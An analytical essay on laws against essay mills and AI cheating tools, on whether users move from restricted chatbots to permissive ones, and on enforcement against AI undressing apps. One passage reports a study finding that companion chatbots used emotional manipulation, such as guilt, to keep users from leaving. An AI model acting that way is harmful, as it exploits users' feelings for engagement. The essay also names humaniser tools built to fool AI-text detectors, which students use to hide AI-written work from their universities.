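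Being based abroad is a better defence. Most large AI companies are American, and England's offences cover only acts in England or Wales. Australia's law applies to foreign companies, but blocking ChatGPT the way TEQSA blocks essay mills would harm businesses that rely on it, and opponents could challenge the block as a restriction on free expression. Gaumann and Veale thought it better for regulators to work with the company, and gave the example of OpenAI, which stopped serving Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. That approach requires a regulator with enough leverage to make the company respond.

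They also argued that if a chatbot is an illegal service, every advertisement for it is illegal too, however innocent the wording. This goes too far for England, because an advertisement that promotes a chatbot as a holiday planner does not offer to complete anyone's assignment.

Gaumann and Veale did not expect anyone to enforce the laws this way. *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans* (Times Higher Education, 2023), which reported their findings, described prosecutions of general chatbots as "highly unlikely".

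### One request under four laws

Suppose a student types "write my 2,000-word history essay" and the software writes it. The table shows how four of the laws would probably apply to a general chatbot and to an app that its maker advertises to students as an essay writer.

| | General chatbot | Essay-writing app for students | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England** | Probably covered, but with a plausible defence | Covered | Whether the company acted in England or Wales, and what it could have found out |
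| **Ireland** | Unclear | Probably covered | Whether generating an essay counts as "undertaking" it in the student's place |
| **New Zealand** | Not covered | Covered if the advertising proves intent | Whether the company intended to give the student an unfair advantage |
| **Australia** | Probably covered | Probably covered | Whether software can do "work" |

In England, the exception for free websites does not cover material prepared in connection with an assignment. An essay written by a chatbot counts as such material, so a free chatbot can't rely on the exception. Gaumann and Veale note that the essay isn't available to everyone, even if the chatbot is, because the software typically writes a different one each time.

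The company's best hope is the defence of reasonable diligence. It could try to prove, for example, that it could not reasonably have found out that the university did not permit this kind of help. The student does not mention the university's rules on AI, and such rules vary between universities. Gaumann and Veale call the English offence "purely" one of strict liability, which understates how useful this defence could be. But a chatbot could easily ask whether the essay is for assessment, and a court might decide that a diligent company would make it ask. The defence would be much weaker if the student had also pasted in instructions that forbid AI and require the essay to be the student's own work.

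A chatbot company presumably lacks the intent required for Ireland's offence of providing an assignment. But the offence of undertaking one in the student's place requires no intent, at least in the text the Law Reform Commission publishes. Gaumann and Veale read this second offence as a rule about exam impersonators, which would probably exclude AI, but their reading is doubtful. If an Irish court rejected it, Ireland's law could be the harshest of the four for AI companies, since this offence has no commercial requirement and no diligence defence. However, courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

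New Zealand's law is the simplest to apply. There is no offence without evidence that the chatbot's maker wanted to give the student an unfair advantage.

A complete history essay easily fits most of the Australian definition if the student had to write it personally, but it is less clear whether the essay counts as "work".

### Can software do "work"?

In the Chegg case, the judge held that "work" means "the intellectual labour performed by the relevant person", not the resulting answer. The experts were all human, and the judgment does not mention AI.

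An AI company could argue that no person did any intellectual labour on the student's essay. Its engineers may have spent years on the model, but they did not work on this essay, and Lenehan accepted that there must be a sufficient connection between the provider's work and the student's task. If "work" meant the finished product, this argument would fail, because the student has an essay to hand in. The judge's definition, chosen partly to avoid an overly narrow law, may therefore have given AI companies a defence.

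TEQSA would have good answers. A company can do something by machine, just as a laundry washes clothes even though nobody there scrubs them. The judge also described "work" as carrying out an action "rather than being limited to the products of such an action", which does not clearly exclude the products. And a student who submits a chatbot's essay avoids the same learning as one who submits a ghostwriter's, which is the harm Parliament wanted to prevent.

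A later court may also find it easy to revisit the definition, because the judge said Chegg would have broken the law under either meaning. No one has yet brought a case that settles whether the law covers AI services, but a court would probably not let a homework company escape it by replacing its experts with software. A court might be more hesitant to apply the law to a general chatbot that millions of people use for other things.

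No published commentary on this point has turned up since the ruling. In Times Higher Education's *Chegg fined by Australian court for facilitating cheating* (2026), the assessment researcher Phill Dawson said the judgment had "symbolic relevance", but generative AI was now the major threat. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, mentioned AI mainly as a reason for Chegg's decline. Neither article discussed whether an AI company could face a similar case.

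The regulator has not publicly treated ChatGPT as an illegal service either. In its April 2024 alert, TEQSA mentioned ChatGPT only as something that might be pushing essay sellers to change their behaviour.

### Apps that write and disguise essays

For their 2023 survey of student apps, Gaumann and Veale used ordinary search engines and the advertising archives that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish. Most of the apps were apparently built on other companies' models.

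Some of these apps wrote essays. AITaskWizard cost $3.99 a month and was marketed as "perfect for A-level and GCSE students", the teenagers who take England's main school exams. BrainstormGPT's website offered to summarise meetings, but its advertisements read "get an essay in 20 minutes". Students could also paste AI-written text into Sourcely and get a list of references, which made it look as if they had done the reading.

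Other companies sold tools for disguising AI text. Phrasly offered "Doctorate" as a writing style and published a blog post called "How to Bypass Turnitin" (many universities use Turnitin to check for plagiarism). QuillBot's premium version cost $100 a year and combined a rewriting tool with a plagiarism checker, so students could check the rewritten text before handing it in.

TikTok removed the videos the researchers had highlighted and banned the accounts behind them, according to GovTech's *AI 'Essay Mills' Advertise on Social Media, Help Students Cheat*. Meta did not respond to the reporter.

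Nobody appears to have repeated the archive search in 2026, so it is unclear whether paid advertisements have become more or less common. But the tools are still easy to find. Constantin's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found TikTok and YouTube full of tutorials for two kinds of product. "Humanisers" rewrite AI text so it no longer sounds like a chatbot. "Autotypers" enter an essay into a document over several hours, with fake typos and corrections, so the editing history looks genuine. Both large technology companies and start-ups promote such tools on social media, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026).

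*Triospect* (2026), a paper about detecting AI text, still listed Phrasly among commercial humanisers. A competitor, Undetectable AI, claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026 and promised refunds if a detector caught its text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The user count is a marketing claim, and many of the users may not be students. But when the researchers ran AI-written text through Undetectable AI, two well-known detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, each missed more than 96% of the results.

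Humanisers can also introduce errors into an essay. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested 11 commercial tools and found that every one altered details in a large share of documents, mostly by rewording quotations. Many also changed names and numbers. A student who uses one may avoid detection but hand in an essay that misquotes its sources.

The boldest product is Silent Student, which a Wyoming start-up called Eldorado Ignition launched in about September 2026. According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), the student logs in to a school account through the app and picks a course. The software then finds, completes and submits the assignments, though on the teaching platform Canvas the student has to approve an essay before it is submitted. In the company's demonstration, the software completed a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and got all eight graded items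 right. Subscriptions cost $11.99 to $49.99 a month.

The company told a reporter that "the final responsibility lies with the students", which is similar to what essay mills say. It also reserves the right to close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice. A service that hands in the work is hard to defend as a study aid, so even a law that requires intent might cover it. But neither Wyoming nor Delaware, where Phrasly is based, is among the 17 American states that Gaumann and Veale list as having a law on contract cheating.

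Humanisers, which rewrite text to fool AI detectors, are a harder case. Gaumann and Veale argue that rewriting an essay in this way can count as completing "part" of it under English law. That is plausible when a chatbot wrote the essay. But a student who wrote the whole essay might use the same tool for fear that a detector will wrongly flag it, and the seller can say that the tool is for preventing such errors.

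Companies that prohibit cheating can also end up distributing humanisers. According to *DAMAGE* (2025), two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, were humanisers in January 2025.

### Too narrow or too broad

A law that requires proof that the seller meant to help students cheat may cover a company that publishes advice on fooling Turnitin, but probably not a competitor that sells the same software as a "writing assistant". Without that requirement, the law would also cover mainstream products. Constantin reports that Grammarly offers teachers a tool for spotting AI text, while the same app will generate text and "humanise" it. GPTZero, which sells one of the best-known detectors, can also write a full paper with citations.

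Prosecutors are unlikely to treat companies like these as criminal essay mills, and governments that want AI investment have little reason to encourage such prosecutions. Gaumann and Veale therefore see a broad law as largely symbolic for AI. They also doubt that making general chatbots illegal would deter students, who would not think of ChatGPT as a criminal enterprise.

The dilemma is real, but it doesn't explain most of the lack of enforcement. England has not brought even an ordinary essay mill to court, and New Zealand's narrow law has produced no known conviction either. A prosecutor could also charge an app that openly sells essays and leave ChatGPT alone. But if enforcement relies on that discretion, companies cannot tell from the law which products are safe to sell.

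Prosecutors in other fields may make a similar distinction. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines whether AI companies are liable when users generate child sexual abuse material. It describes prosecution as more likely if a company designed its product for uses that include pornography, and it too recommends clearer legislation.

While prosecutors aren't enforcing the essay mill laws, advertising platforms decide what those laws mean in practice. TikTok told the reporter in 2023 that it allowed some advertisements for apps like ChatGPT but not "misleading or dishonest" ones. This is TikTok's own standard, and an advertisement that honestly offers an illegal essay could meet it. Gaumann and Veale point out that Google and Meta have a conflict of interest, because a broad reading of the law could outlaw AI products they sell.

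### What Gaumann and Veale recommended

Gaumann and Veale proposed a safe harbour that would exempt general-purpose AI companies from the essay mill offences if they helped universities and regulators deal with cheating. Essay mills would be unlikely to agree to that, so the law could stay broad without making every chatbot illegal.

One possible condition is watermarking, in which the company builds a hidden statistical pattern into the model's choice of words so that a detector can recognise the text. But students can disguise the pattern. *DAMAGE* tested SynthID, Google's watermark, and found that detection dropped sharply after paraphrasing software rewrote the text.

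Another proposal is an answer bank. Universities would send their exam questions securely to AI companies, which would keep any answers their models gave. Plagiarism checkers could then search those answers for matches. Veale said in Times Higher Education's *Call to force AI firms to help universities catch essay cheats* (2024) that the companies should not block the questions. This helps because a student who gets an answer has no immediate reason to try a more permissive service. But a humaniser might change the answer enough to avoid a match, and the bank would contain nothing from companies that refused to take part.

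The third condition looks the most practical. A regulator would type a distinctive question into an essay app, and AI companies would search their records for it. The company that found the question could close the app's account. This method relies on the apps' dependence on larger companies, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise AI text in a student's essay. An app could avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own servers, which Gaumann and Veale expected more sophisticated essay mills to do.

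They also wanted governments to make AI companies enforce their own terms, and to give regulators the power to prosecute and to publish guidance on what is legal. They suggested that universities could share the cost of searching advertising archives and reporting illegal services to platforms and payment companies. Veale thought advertising was the best place to intervene. "You can choke a key point in the system," he told Times Higher Education in 2023.

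Enforcing essay mill bans through platforms would be easier in Ireland than in England. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must let people report illegal content, and they can lose their legal protection if they ignore a valid report. Gaumann and Veale think Irish essay mill law falls within that system. They doubt that the UK's Online Safety Act covers England's main offence, because selling an essay has no individual victim.

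Few people have replied to these proposals in print. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London, commenting on the 2023 research, told a reporter that "AI is just standard technology", which both students and ghostwriters would use. The article, republished by GovTech, also suggested that pursuing individual advertisements might be futile because there were so many services. Neither point is a rebuttal of the legal argument, but both cast doubt on how much a clearer law would achieve.

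England has not adopted the safe harbour. In January 2026 the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* still contained no exemption for AI companies.

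## Do users leave a restricted AI product for a permissive one?

Some users do switch, and permissive providers try to recruit them. After the chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in late 2025, smaller apps with weak age checks tried to attract the teenagers it had turned away. The share who moved is unclear. The best measurements come from pornography sites in the United States, where age-verification laws led some large sites to block their users while others ignored the law. Users moved about a fifth of the time they had spent on the restricted sites to other sites and cut out about another fifth. They still spent the rest on the restricted sites, probably by disguising their location.

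A safety-restricted product can therefore prevent some harm even when its customers can easily switch providers. The amount depends on how many switch and what their new provider allows.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

Suppose a provider refuses N harmful requests. A share of them, d, moves to another supplier, and each request that moves does r times as much harm as it would have done at the original provider. The harm avoided, counted in original requests, is:

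N × (1 − d × r)

The table works this out for 1,000 refused requests. The values of d and r are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Share that moves (d) | Harm per moved request (r) | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 520 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −80 |

In the first row, 600 requests move and do as much harm as 480 of the original requests would have, so refusing prevents the harm from the other 520. In the last row, 900 requests move and do as much harm as 1,080 original requests would have, so refusing makes things slightly worse.

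A refusal stops reducing harm once d × r reaches 1, where d is the share of refused requests that move to a permissive product and r is how harmful they are there relative to the original product. If 90% of requests move, they need to become only about 11% more harmful to cancel the benefit, compared with 67% if 60% move. A provider should therefore worry most about where its users go when nearly all of them are leaving.

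Users are more likely to leave a restricted product when another supplier is free, easy to find and good enough for the job. They are less likely to leave when they would have to pay a stranger or abandon something they value, such as months of conversation with one chatbot character. Determined users are also more likely to switch, and someone who has spent weeks planning a fraud probably won't give up after one refusal. Intermediaries can reduce switching, for example when an app store removes nudification services. Competitors have the most direct influence, because users gain nothing by moving to a company that refuses the same request.

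The harm per request falls if the next provider's model is less capable, for example if it writes less convincing scam emails. It rises if the next provider lacks safeguards that the first one had, or adds dangers of its own, as essay mills did when they blackmailed their customers. People may also make more harmful requests once nothing stops them, and r should include that extra harm too.

The formula covers only harmful requests. A restriction that also blocks harmless ones has a further downside, which can be large if a company shuts out a whole group of users.

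### What happened when Pornhub shut out its users

Louisiana introduced the first American age-verification law for pornography sites in January 2023, and 24 other states followed. Sites must check that visitors are adults, usually by asking for government identification or credit card details. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors from most of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks.

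Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used this split to find out where people went. They had browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had installed tracking software on their computers or phones. Each time Pornhub shut down in a state, they compared devices there with devices in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before the shutdown to eight weeks after. Pornhub use had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so the shutdowns probably caused the later difference.

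The records also show how many people bypassed the block. Pornhub determines a visitor's location from their internet address, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. The tracking software recorded even visits made through a VPN, and the panel's registration details gave each device's approximate location. When a device in a blocked state still spent time on Pornhub, the researchers inferred that its owner was probably using a VPN.

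Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on pornography sites fell by only 8%, partly because about half of all viewing on the 25 most-used sites was already on sites that never complied, so the laws hardly affected it. The table shows what happened to the other half, which had been on sites that later restricted access.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
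| Continued on the same sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

The displacement rate is 21% as a share of all the time on the restricted sites. But that total includes time from people who used VPNs, whom the sites never turned away. Of the time that the restrictions actually stopped, half moved to another site and half ended, so the displacement rate is 50%. If VPNs stopped working, a larger share of VPN users would probably go to a rival, because they had already shown that they would make an effort to keep watching.

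Suppose 1,000 harmful AI requests followed the same pattern. About 590 would get through anyway, 205 would move to another provider and 205 would not happen. The restriction would still reduce harm overall unless the requests that moved became more than twice as harmful.

Brown and his colleagues also found that nearly all the displaced viewing went to XVideos and XNXX, the next most popular sites, which many of the users presumably knew already. Viewing did not shift meaningfully to sites outside the top 25. This is mildly reassuring, because people who leave a restricted service could in theory end up on the most obscure and dangerous sites.

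Google searches moved in the same direction. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state studied with a synthetic control, a weighted average of states without an age-verification law that was built to resemble it. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for a large noncompliant site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The researchers had published their plan in advance, and the results held up under many different modelling choices.

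These percentages do not give a displacement rate, because a 48% rise for one site may represent far fewer people than a 51% fall for another, and one search can lead to many visits or none. The browsing panel is better evidence of how much people moved, though both studies suggest movement in the same direction.

Traffic to a single site can be even more misleading. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reported that Pornhub's visits from the UK had fallen by 77% since age checks began in July 2025. A British visitor who uses a VPN to appear to be abroad would count towards that fall. In the American panel, a 54% fall at Pornhub came with only an 8% fall in total viewing, so the British figure is weak evidence of how much less pornography people watched.

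The panel also has gaps. It did not record private browsing, which may account for many visits to such sites, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. It included only adults, whereas the laws aim to protect children. The indirect evidence on children is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

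### How far these figures apply to AI

Like Pornhub, a popular chatbot has well-known competitors that cost little or nothing to try, and it may restrict its service while some of them do not. It is reasonable to expect the same three responses from chatbot users, but probably not in the same proportions.

VPNs worked so well because Pornhub was blocking users by location. If a chatbot refuses a request wherever it comes from, a VPN doesn't help, and the user has to reword the request or find another way around the refusal. This can be easy or very hard, depending on the model. The 59% of viewing time that stayed on the restricted sites is therefore a poor guide to how many requests would get past a chatbot's refusal.

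AI products also differ more in quality than free video sites, which are fairly good substitutes for one another. A weaker model may be unable to help with a difficult cyberattack. In that case r would be low, and restricting the strongest models can prevent harm even if every frustrated user goes elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for essays or romantic role-play, since a mediocre model can do both well enough to satisfy many users.

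A misuse filter also turns away a smaller group than Pornhub did, and its users want something specific, whereas Pornhub turned away millions of adults who were doing nothing illegal. Some of the filtered users will be more determined than the average Pornhub viewer, though others may have asked out of curiosity and will forget about it.

An earlier change at Pornhub is closer to a company tightening its own content rules. After a newspaper article about child abuse material on the site, Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders but stayed open. Brown and his colleagues cite research by Madio and others, who found that some users then moved to competing sites, so partial restrictions can also drive people away.

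### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of AI characters, most of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Australia's eSafety Commissioner also dates the change to 25 November, although the company later told a court that it had restricted teenagers over several months.

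Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users at the time, and fewer than 10% of them said they were under 18, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand (*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). A year later it had about 12 million, according to a sworn declaration in its bankruptcy case, which Rijo (2026) described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

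Users who had said they were minors could account for at most a quarter of the missing 8 million, even if all of them went elsewhere, because there were fewer than 2 million of them. Some of the others may have been teenagers who had lied about their age, but Character.AI had also annoyed its adult users. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt over advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models, as well as guardrails.

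Some teenagers may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes weak enforcement that made it easy to sign up with a false age, and gives anecdotal reports of continued access. The company had planned stricter checks, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Software would estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and the company would ask for a face scan or identity document if that failed. Teenagers who get past these checks are still using the restricted product, as Pornhub viewers with a VPN are, so they do not count towards displacement.

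Others did look for a replacement. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that Reddit filled with teenagers asking for alternatives, and that developers of small companion apps replied. Dennis Colley, who launched the app HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He put the age of HereHaven's core users at roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong found the first 10,000 users for another app, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Many of those users came from Character.AI communities.

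OpenCharacter eventually had 100,000 users, and Seewa AI had nearly 400. If all of them had been teenagers from Character.AI, they would have made up about 5% of 2 million. But the Bureau found dozens of such apps, and some banned users went to larger uncensored services. The share of banned users who moved to permissive products could therefore be several times higher, or it could be lower if most of the apps' users were adults.

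The evidence that harm per user could rise is better. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read all of them and see the intimate photos users had uploaded. Many of the apps asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models whose safeguards had been removed. One popular character the Bureau found on these platforms was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". A 15-year-old who moved from Character.AI to an app like these was probably in more danger there.

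The age limit may still have reduced harm overall. If half the teenagers moved and each faced 50% more harm, total harm would still fall by a quarter under the formula. At that displacement rate, the limit would increase total harm only if the harm to those who moved more than doubled. That could happen to a teenager who ends up on the worst apps, but it seems less likely as an average, since others may have moved to mainstream chatbots.

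The more important objection is that many of the blocked conversations were harmless. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes users who accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing everything else. They said many teenagers used the apps for comfort and creativity. Some relied on the chatbots to get through difficult periods, and wanted time to adjust and a replacement. A narrower limit, introduced gradually, might have given teenagers less reason to look for another app, but it would also have left them in long, emotional conversations with a chatbot, which was much of what worried the company's critics.

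### What happens when companies restrict together

Competing AI companies can all refuse the same thing at once, as four did in China during the 2025 gaokao, the national university entrance exam. The exam takes place over a few days each June, and 13.35 million candidates took it that year. During exam hours, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot limited what their chatbots would do with photographs (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*).

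The companies restricted exam help in different ways, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi rejected every image. ByteDance's Doubao would still identify a landscape but refused anything that looked like an exam question. Alibaba's Tongyi disabled its photo-based problem solver but still recognised other pictures. TechSpot reports that one user told Doubao a question had nothing to do with an exam and got the same refusal.

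When the state broadcaster, CCTV, contacted the main AI platforms in 2026, all of them said they would again restrict exam-related features, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). Online homework tools for schoolchildren would also stop answering questions during the exam.

It is not entirely clear who gave the order. In 2025 Doubao told users it was suspending answers "according to relevant requirements", which suggests an official instruction. But less than two weeks before the 2026 exam, Baidu and iFlytek told reporters that they had received no directive, though the iFlytek representative expected all the major models to have some kind of limit. Several ministries, including those for education and policing, had announced a crackdown on high-tech cheating before the exam. Chinese companies probably did not need a detailed order to understand what the government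 wanted, or that a company might face consequences if its chatbot alone kept solving exam papers.

Cooperation was easy for several reasons besides government pressure. The restriction applied for only a few hours a day over four days, so no company could expect to win many permanent customers by ignoring it. The companies also had to recognise only one kind of request, photographs of exam questions, at times they knew in advance. The gaokao is so important to families that a company caught helping candidates cheat would have embarrassed itself. Even so, some people online questioned whether the restriction was necessary.

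They had a point, because candidates can't take phones into the exam halls and the authorities use signal jammers. A candidate who smuggled in a phone and got a signal would have found the best-known chatbots closed, though a model already downloaded to the device would still have worked. The shutdown added a second safeguard to an already secure assessment, and the reports do not measure whether it prevented any cheating. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that some university students who were not taking the exam also lost access to the tools.

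The Chinese example still suggests that the displacement rate depends on what a company's competitors do as well as on its own customers. When only Pornhub and some smaller sites obeyed the American laws, about half the market remained open and users could go to other sites they already knew. In China all the major chatbots restricted the same feature, so a user who wanted a permissive one had to find something less familiar.

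That kind of cooperation would be harder to arrange for restrictions that last all year. A company that broke the agreement could keep the customers it gained, and the others would have to watch for subtle differences in what it allowed. They would also have to agree on what counts as harmful, which is much less obvious for a romantic chatbot than for a photograph of an exam paper. Outside China, such an agreement between companies might violate competition law.

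### The pressure to loosen restrictions

Companies that restrict their products when competitors don't can lose customers. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch in 2025 that the company had lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier protections for teenagers, such as filtered characters and limits on romantic conversations. He expected to lose more by banning under-18s from open-ended chats. The company went ahead with the ban after several lawsuits, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself.

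Character.AI was bankrupt less than a year later. Its accounts suggest a more basic problem than safety restrictions, though competitors could easily take the bankruptcy as a warning about them. In August 2026, the company had revenue of $5.3 million ($2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising) and an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million. Computing made up 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, the company spent about $6 million that month on running its AI, which was more than its revenue.

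Subscriptions also brought in nearly five times as much as in January 2024, and monthly advertising revenue had risen fivefold since July 2025. Revenue might have grown faster with teenagers still chatting, but bringing back the few who had paid would not have closed such a large gap. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits that frightened investors were about too little protection for children, so the legal part of that explanation suggests that weak restrictions hurt the company.

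Small developers face the commercial pressure with less fear of being sued. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away. He also said of the industry, "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails." His own app, however, had raised its minimum age from 13 to 16. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented the mother in the Character.AI case, called the competition for Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom".

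The incentive affects large companies too. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye to one of the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to try to keep the user from leaving. In a follow-up study, manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that removes these tactics makes its product safer but gives up some of the users' time it could have sold to advertisers.

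Chatbot makers can avoid much of this conflict by making a safeguard optional. In a study mode, for example, the chatbot guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Students who only want the answer can turn the mode off, so the company is unlikely to lose them to a competitor, but students who want to cheat can turn it off too.

These examples show why a company might loosen its restrictions, but not that most will, because pressure from courts and regulators can be stronger. That pressure falls mainly on companies that are large and easy to find. Brown and his colleagues suspect that Pornhub obeyed the age-verification laws partly because it was the most visible company in its industry and had already been through one scandal. XVideos and XNXX, which were less famous and had a parent company in the Czech Republic, gained viewers by not complying. Chegg was in much the same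 position as Pornhub, because the Australian regulator could sue it but could not find the anonymous mills.

The advantage of ignoring the law may not last. Florida later sued XVideos and XNXX, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, was investigating a large companion service over its age checks when the Bureau published its report. If permissive providers expect to be sued or investigated too, they have less to gain from their competitors' caution.

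Companies that sell to businesses and schools also have reason to keep their restrictions because their customers want them. A bank does not want its customer service chatbot to flirt, and a school that buys an AI tutor would rather it did not write students' homework. A provider that removed these restrictions could lose sales, so the market may not always reward permissiveness. This incentive depends on the people who choose the product being different from those who would like to misuse it.

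For the same reason, it does little to reduce displacement. A school can choose a tutor that refuses to write essays, but its pupils can open a different chatbot on their phones at home. Companion apps have no institutional customers like schools to keep them cautious. Character.AI earned money from subscribers and from advertisements shown to people who spent an average of two hours a day on the app. A stricter competitor would have had to win over the same people.

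## What have bans on AI undressing apps achieved?

Authorities have acted faster against nudification services than they did against essay mills, and in more countries. They have pushed popular sites out of California, Australia and Britain, and an EU-wide ban on the tools took effect on 2 December 2026. However, there is no good evidence that people now make fewer fake nudes. The ten most-visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, above the monthly total for 16 leading sites before the first big lawsuit against them.

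AI undressing apps are the closest AI parallel to essay mills. Many are small sites with hidden owners, often abroad, and they sell something that mainstream AI companies refuse to make. They ought to be easier targets than essay mills, because a fake nude, unlike a bought essay, has an obvious victim who may complain. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to undress a photograph of somebody else, whereas a ghostwriter's work can resemble a tutor's or an editor's.

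| Action | Start | What the authority or company did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco lawsuit** | August 2024 | Sued over 16 leading sites, later more | 11 sites closed, at least in California; two settlements |
| **US Take It Down Act** | May 2025 | Made it a crime to publish the images; gave platforms 48 hours to remove them | In force; does not ban the tools |
| **Meta lawsuit** | June 2025 | Sued an app maker in Hong Kong over its advertising | No known judgment |
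| **Australian enforcement** | September 2025 | Warned or directed providers of the most-used services | Seven services gone, complying or promising to comply |
| **British fine** | November 2025 | Fined one provider £55,000 in total | Site unavailable in the UK |
| **British Grok investigation** | January 2026 | Investigated X, the social media platform | Still open, with no finding |
| **British ban on the tools** | April 2026 | Made it a crime to make or supply them | Police guidance issued; no known prosecution |
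| **EU ban on the tools** | December 2026 | Prohibited selling, providing or using them | Nine of the ten biggest sites still online on the first day |

### San Francisco's lawsuit

In the summer of 2024, a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still online. That August, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited undressing sites, some of them based in Estonia, Serbia and the UK. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of the year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

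By June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One company had accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. The city got these results without a trial, partly because some companies that manage web addresses were willing to help take the sites down.

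Progress then slowed. Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu the following February for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By then the city had served papers on eight defendants, and two had settled. Chiu expected default judgments against at least three others, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. The number of closed sites had risen by only one, to 11, and Chiu could confirm the closures only in California.

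That limit matters more for undressing apps than it did for essay mills. A student at an Australian university usually lives in Australia, so an Australian block affects most of the people who might cheat there. But if an undressing app withdraws from California, a user elsewhere can still upload a photograph of a woman who lives there. Local withdrawal does help with the cases that have caused the most alarm, in which pupils make fake nudes of their classmates.

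### Withdrawals from Australia and Britain

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, acted first against a UK-based company whose services people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. On 2 September 2025, the regulator formally warned the company that it had no effective systems to prevent its services from generating child sexual exploitation material, or to detect such material automatically in their output (eSafety, 2025). That November, the regulator announced that the company had withdrawn three services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month (eSafety, 2025).

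The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected this to have "a tangible impact" on the number of children who became victims, according to eSafety, but no count of victims before and after has been found.

All three services later returned to Australia under new ownership, with age checks. Meanwhile, in May 2026, the regulator gave another service, which received 50,000 Australian visits a month, 14 days to introduce age checks. That service and two associated ones withdrew in June, and the provider of another promised to comply. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* counts these among the country's seven most-used services, which had together received hundreds of thousands of visits a month. All seven had withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

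The 2026 directions only required the services to keep out children, so an adult who passes an age check may still be able to make a fake nude of a colleague on a service that complies. Australia's separate standard on child abuse material continues to apply. Inman Grant acknowledged that age checks were no "silver bullet" but called them a critical safeguard. They do address a large part of the problem in schools, since a 14-year-old who can't get past the check can't use the service.

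Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, took a similar approach. It fined the provider of one nudification site £50,000 for not having adequate age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request (Ofcom, 2025). Neither fine was for making fake nudes. The provider had blocked visitors with UK internet addresses soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took that into account when it set the amount.

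San Francisco was suing the same provider, one of the three companies against which Chiu expected a default judgment. So authorities on two continents had identified the same supplier, but each could act only for its own territory. Essay mills pose the same jurisdictional problem, except that here both enforcers knew who the provider was.

### Why the suppliers left

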